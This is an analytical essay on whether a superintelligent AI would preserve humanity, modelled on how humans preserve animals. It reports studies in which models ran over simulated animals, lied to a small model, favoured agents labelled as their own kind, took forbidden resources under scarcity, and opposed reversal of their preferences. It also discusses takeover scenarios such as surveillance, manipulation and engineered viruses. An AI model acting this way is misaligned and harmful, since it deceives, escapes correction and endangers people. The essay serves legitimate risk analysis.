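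*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) put nine models in charge of tractors in a simulated cornfield. When an animal blocked the route, the model could drive over it, which used no extra fuel, or go around it, which usually used two units. The tractors had more than enough fuel for the whole harvest. One version of the instructions said that the drivers' morality would count towards their score, without mentioning animals, while the other left morality out. The table shows how often eight of the models drove over the animal.

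| Model | Morality counts | Morality not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The models understood the controls, since they almost never hit rocks that would damage the tractor. All nine killed wild animals more often than farm animals, perhaps because farm animals belong to somebody. The task was described as a game in some models' reasoning, and they might behave differently with a real tractor.

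The relationship between a large model and a small one may be the closest analogy to that between a superintelligence and humanity. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to design experiments that might harm another model, if models can be harmed, and varied which of 66 models was the subject. Claude expressed more concern for larger models, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between size and concern (1 would mean that the two orders matched exactly). Before making a false promise to a very small model, Claude reasoned that lying to it "isn't a meaningful ethical issue". That is defensible, since the smallest models are the least likely to have experiences that matter, but a superintelligence could reason the same way about us.

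Claude also favoured agents labelled as Claude models. In one test, it gave resources to a GPT-5.5 agent labelled as a Claude model 51% of the time, and to a Claude agent labelled as GPT-5.5 15% of the time. Cassel and colleagues warn that behaviour like this need not come from concern for anyone's welfare.

Training can also shift a model's attitudes to third parties as a side effect. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026), researchers steered models towards asserting that they were conscious. The models' survey answers became more like people's, and their beliefs about animals' capacities changed too.

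An AI that learned from human writing is more likely to care about people than a mind with no human origins. So far, though, that care looks less dependable than human care, which leads most farmers to avoid driving over a pig even without written instructions.

### Need

People depend on living nature for food, water and a tolerable climate. In 2007 Alexandra-Maria Klein and colleagues found that 87 of 115 leading food crops rely at least partly on animals for pollination. New York City gets most of its water from the Catskill Mountains and nearby valleys, and since the 1990s it has paid to protect land there because a filtration plant would cost much more. Such protection tends to last because the people who pay for it would suffer if it ended.

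An AI would need people at first, to run power stations and build chips. Once machines could do this work, it would have much less reason to keep people around. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, another page from Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, points out that a human and an AI playing chess together now do worse than the AI alone. It adds that a superintelligence that wanted varied advice could design minds more varied than ours.

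This difference matters less for the animals Musk has in mind, since people preserve gorillas even though hardly anyone needs them. If a dominant AI did not need humans, humanity would be in a worse position than a forest that people protect because it supplies their reservoir, but in no worse a position than gorillas.

Being needed can also be terrible for an animal. Chickens are the most numerous birds in the world because people want their meat and eggs, but farmers typically raise the meat birds in crowded sheds and slaughter them at about six weeks old. An AI that had no use for people would be less likely to keep them, but it would also have less reason to exploit them.

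### Speech

Zookeepers have to work out from a polar bear's pacing that something is wrong, whereas people could tell an AI, which should make it easier for a well-meaning one to give them good lives. Some evidence suggests that models respond to complaints. Cassel and colleagues found that when another agent was struggling with a task, Claude kept to its own work if the agent's message showed little or moderate distress, but nearly always helped if the distress was severe.

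People could also bargain. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that even a misaligned and greedy AI might treat humans well if it had the right incentives. It would cooperate if people could punish it. If they couldn't, they might still trade on credit, taking goods first and paying later out of what they produced, so the AI would lose the payment if it killed them. Even on the paper's account, humanity does worse as its position weakens. Credit also works only if people can make something the AI wants, and it may not need anything from them.

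Agreements are fragile when only the weaker side needs them. In 1868 the United States signed a treaty that reserved the Black Hills for the Sioux, but prospectors soon found gold there, and Congress took the land in 1877. Unlike animals, the Sioux could argue their case, and in 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million. But the judgment took a century and depended on a court that the stronger side obeyed. It also didn't return the land, so the Sioux, who wanted the hills back, refused the money.

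Speech would also let people plan a revolt or build a rival system, dangers that gorillas have never posed to us. An AI might therefore monitor what people said to one another or keep them apart. It could also use speech to persuade them, which we cannot do with animals. A superintelligence might get people to agree to almost anything, and then cite their consent as justification.

### Cost

Farmers and wildlife often compete for the same land, and the conflict gets worse as the human population grows. An AI that expanded into space could find nearly everything it wanted away from Earth. Humanity would then be like the animals in north-eastern Greenland's national park, which is safe mainly because few people want to use the ice. Preservation would be more likely and would last longer, but only after the AI had expanded.

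Being easy to protect helps humans only if the AI cares about them at all. In the tractor game, about a fifth of the detours used no extra fuel, and even then some models drove over the animal. Models that did show care were less likely to act on it when they had to give up more. Claude Sonnet 5 killed 17% of the animals it met when going around them took one unit of fuel and 38.7% when the detour took eight, according to Brazilek and colleagues. When Claude Opus 4.8 was monitoring conversations between other agents, it always stepped in to stop one from abusing another if this left fewer than three conversations unchecked. In half of the test conversations, it stepped in less often as the number left unchecked rose towards 200.

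Scarcity can make AI models behave worse too. In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) put 11 models in a simulation where they could survive by taking a forbidden resource that humans depended on. Many behaved less ethically when resources were scarce. This is another reason to expect the early years, before an AI expanded into space, to be the most dangerous for people.

### One preserver or many

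Many separate groups have preserved species. The European bison survived because foreign zoos had some when the Białowieża herd died out, and wolves could return to Yellowstone because Canada still had them. Courts and campaigners have also delayed governments that wanted to stop protecting a species. If a single AI were dominant, no court could overrule it, and people would have nowhere to live outside its control.

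Several AIs might be safer than one, depending on how many of them have to be friendly. If there are five, and each has an independent 50% chance (an invented figure) of wanting to preserve humanity, the chance that at least one wants to is about 97%, while the chance that all five do is about 3%.

- If one friendly AI is enough, because it can defend the people in its territory, humanity's chance is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.
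- If one unfriendly AI can kill everyone, for example with an engineered virus, all five must be friendly, and the chance is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

Bison were in the first situation, since poachers in Białowieża couldn't reach a zoo in Sweden. Humans might be in the second.

The AIs' values would probably not be independent of one another either. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences become more alike as the models become more capable, and suggested that this is because they learn from much the same data. Variety can also disappear with a change of instructions. In the tractor game, kill rates ranged from almost none to almost all when the instructions included morality, but the models behaved nearly identically without it.

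Competition among the powerful can help or hurt the weak. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* cites research suggesting that rulers treat their subjects better when they compete with other jurisdictions. But competition can turn into war, which has been very bad for wildlife. Competition might also make AIs less kind, if those that spent resources on people grew more slowly than those that didn't. Countries rarely lose power because they have national parks, so conservation offers little evidence on how strong this pressure would be.

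### Values that drift and values that stay fixed

Human values usually change slowly, as younger people with different values replace older ones. AI systems have changed much faster. Jotautaitė and colleagues report that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet condemned 30%, 19% and 21% of the speciesist statements, and that Gemini's rate fell by about six percentage points with each version. The wording of instructions can change a model's behavior even more. In the tractor game, four lines of driving instructions that didn't mention animals raised the share of animals that Gemini 2.5 Flash killed from about 4% to 39%.

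Rapid turnover of AI generations is a risk in itself. If each new generation had a 1% chance of abandoning a commitment, a human commitment would have a 96% chance of lasting a century, or about four generations (0.99⁴). If AI developers, or the AIs themselves, produced two generations a year, an AI commitment would have to survive 200 generations in that time, and its chance would be 13% (0.99²⁰⁰).

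A superintelligence might instead stop its values from changing. It would be more likely to get whatever it wanted if its successors wanted the same thing. It could also copy itself exactly and check the copies for errors. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more opposed to futures in which their preferences had been reversed, though this doesn't show that today's models resist retraining.

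An AI with fixed values could give people much more lasting protection than any animal has had. If an AI had the power to preserve humanity, and there were a 50% chance that it would settle permanently on doing so, humanity's chance of still being protected after a thousand years would also be about 50%. If protection were instead rolled back at the constant rate estimated for parks in Amazonia, that chance would be under 1%.

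In the other half of cases, the AI's values would be fixed and nobody could change them. Americans once wanted wolves dead and later wanted them back, and Yellowstone has wolves today because of that change. Such an AI could not change in this way, even if it kept people alive in conditions they hated. An AI whose values drifted could come to treat people better, provided they survived the periods when it treated them badly.

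### Copies

In 1844, fishermen on an Icelandic island killed the last known breeding pair of great auks because collectors would pay for specimens, which had become more valuable as the bird grew rarer. A good specimen can replace the living animal for someone who mainly wants a record of the species.

Substitutes for living animals are still poor. Gene banks can preserve a ferret's cells but not its learned behavior or its prairie habitat, and few people who love whales would accept a film in place of a living one. A superintelligence could probably make much better records of people, perhaps detailed enough to run as simulations, which would make it less likely to preserve living people.

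Philosophers disagree about whether a copy of a person running on a computer would be conscious, and whether it would be the same person. If it were conscious and the same person, people might survive as copies and could in principle live very well. But whoever ran the copies could pause, edit or duplicate them, so the copies would be even more dependent than animals in a zoo.

### Stronger observers

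A superintelligence might one day meet more powerful aliens, or AIs built by aliens, and they might judge it by how it had treated its makers. It might also suspect that it was living in a simulation run to test its behavior. Killing humanity can't be undone, and sparing it might require few resources, so an AI that cared nothing for people could still keep them alive as a precaution.

The main objection is that the AI wouldn't know what such observers wanted. They might despise an AI that killed its makers, but they might also admire its ruthlessness or want something no human has thought of. Philosophers have made the same objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God in case God exists. They point out that there are many possible gods, and some might punish the belief. Most of the Americans who shot passenger pigeons believed that a god would judge them, and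 many also believed that this god had given people dominion over the animals.

A defender can reply that the possibilities don't cancel out, because any civilisation that had kept control of its own AI would have a reason to want AIs to treat their makers well, while few observers would have a reason to reward killing them. That seems right, but nobody knows how much weight an AI would give it. The argument also gives little reason to expect that people would live well. Distant observers might find it hard to tell a flourishing humanity from a miserable one, or from a fake, and the AI would need to do only as much as they could check. It would also stay cautious only while it was unsure whether anyone was watching.

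### Which differences matter most

The origin of an AI's values matters most, because many other factors depend on it. If preserving humanity takes few resources, that helps only if the AI cares about people at least slightly, and people's objections help only if it listens. Whether its values stay fixed is the next most important factor, since even a small yearly chance that they will change adds up over centuries. The number of AIs could matter as much, but it isn't clear whether having more of them would make people safer.

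It matters less whether an AI would need humans or whether observers stronger than the AI might exist. People already preserve gorillas without needing them, and guesses about what unknown observers want are a weak basis for hope.

Some differences between an AI's position over humans and ours over animals could help people survive without helping them live well. For example, an AI whose values never changed could protect people for far longer than any government has protected a park. But if it misunderstood what they wanted, they would have to live with the mistake for just as long.
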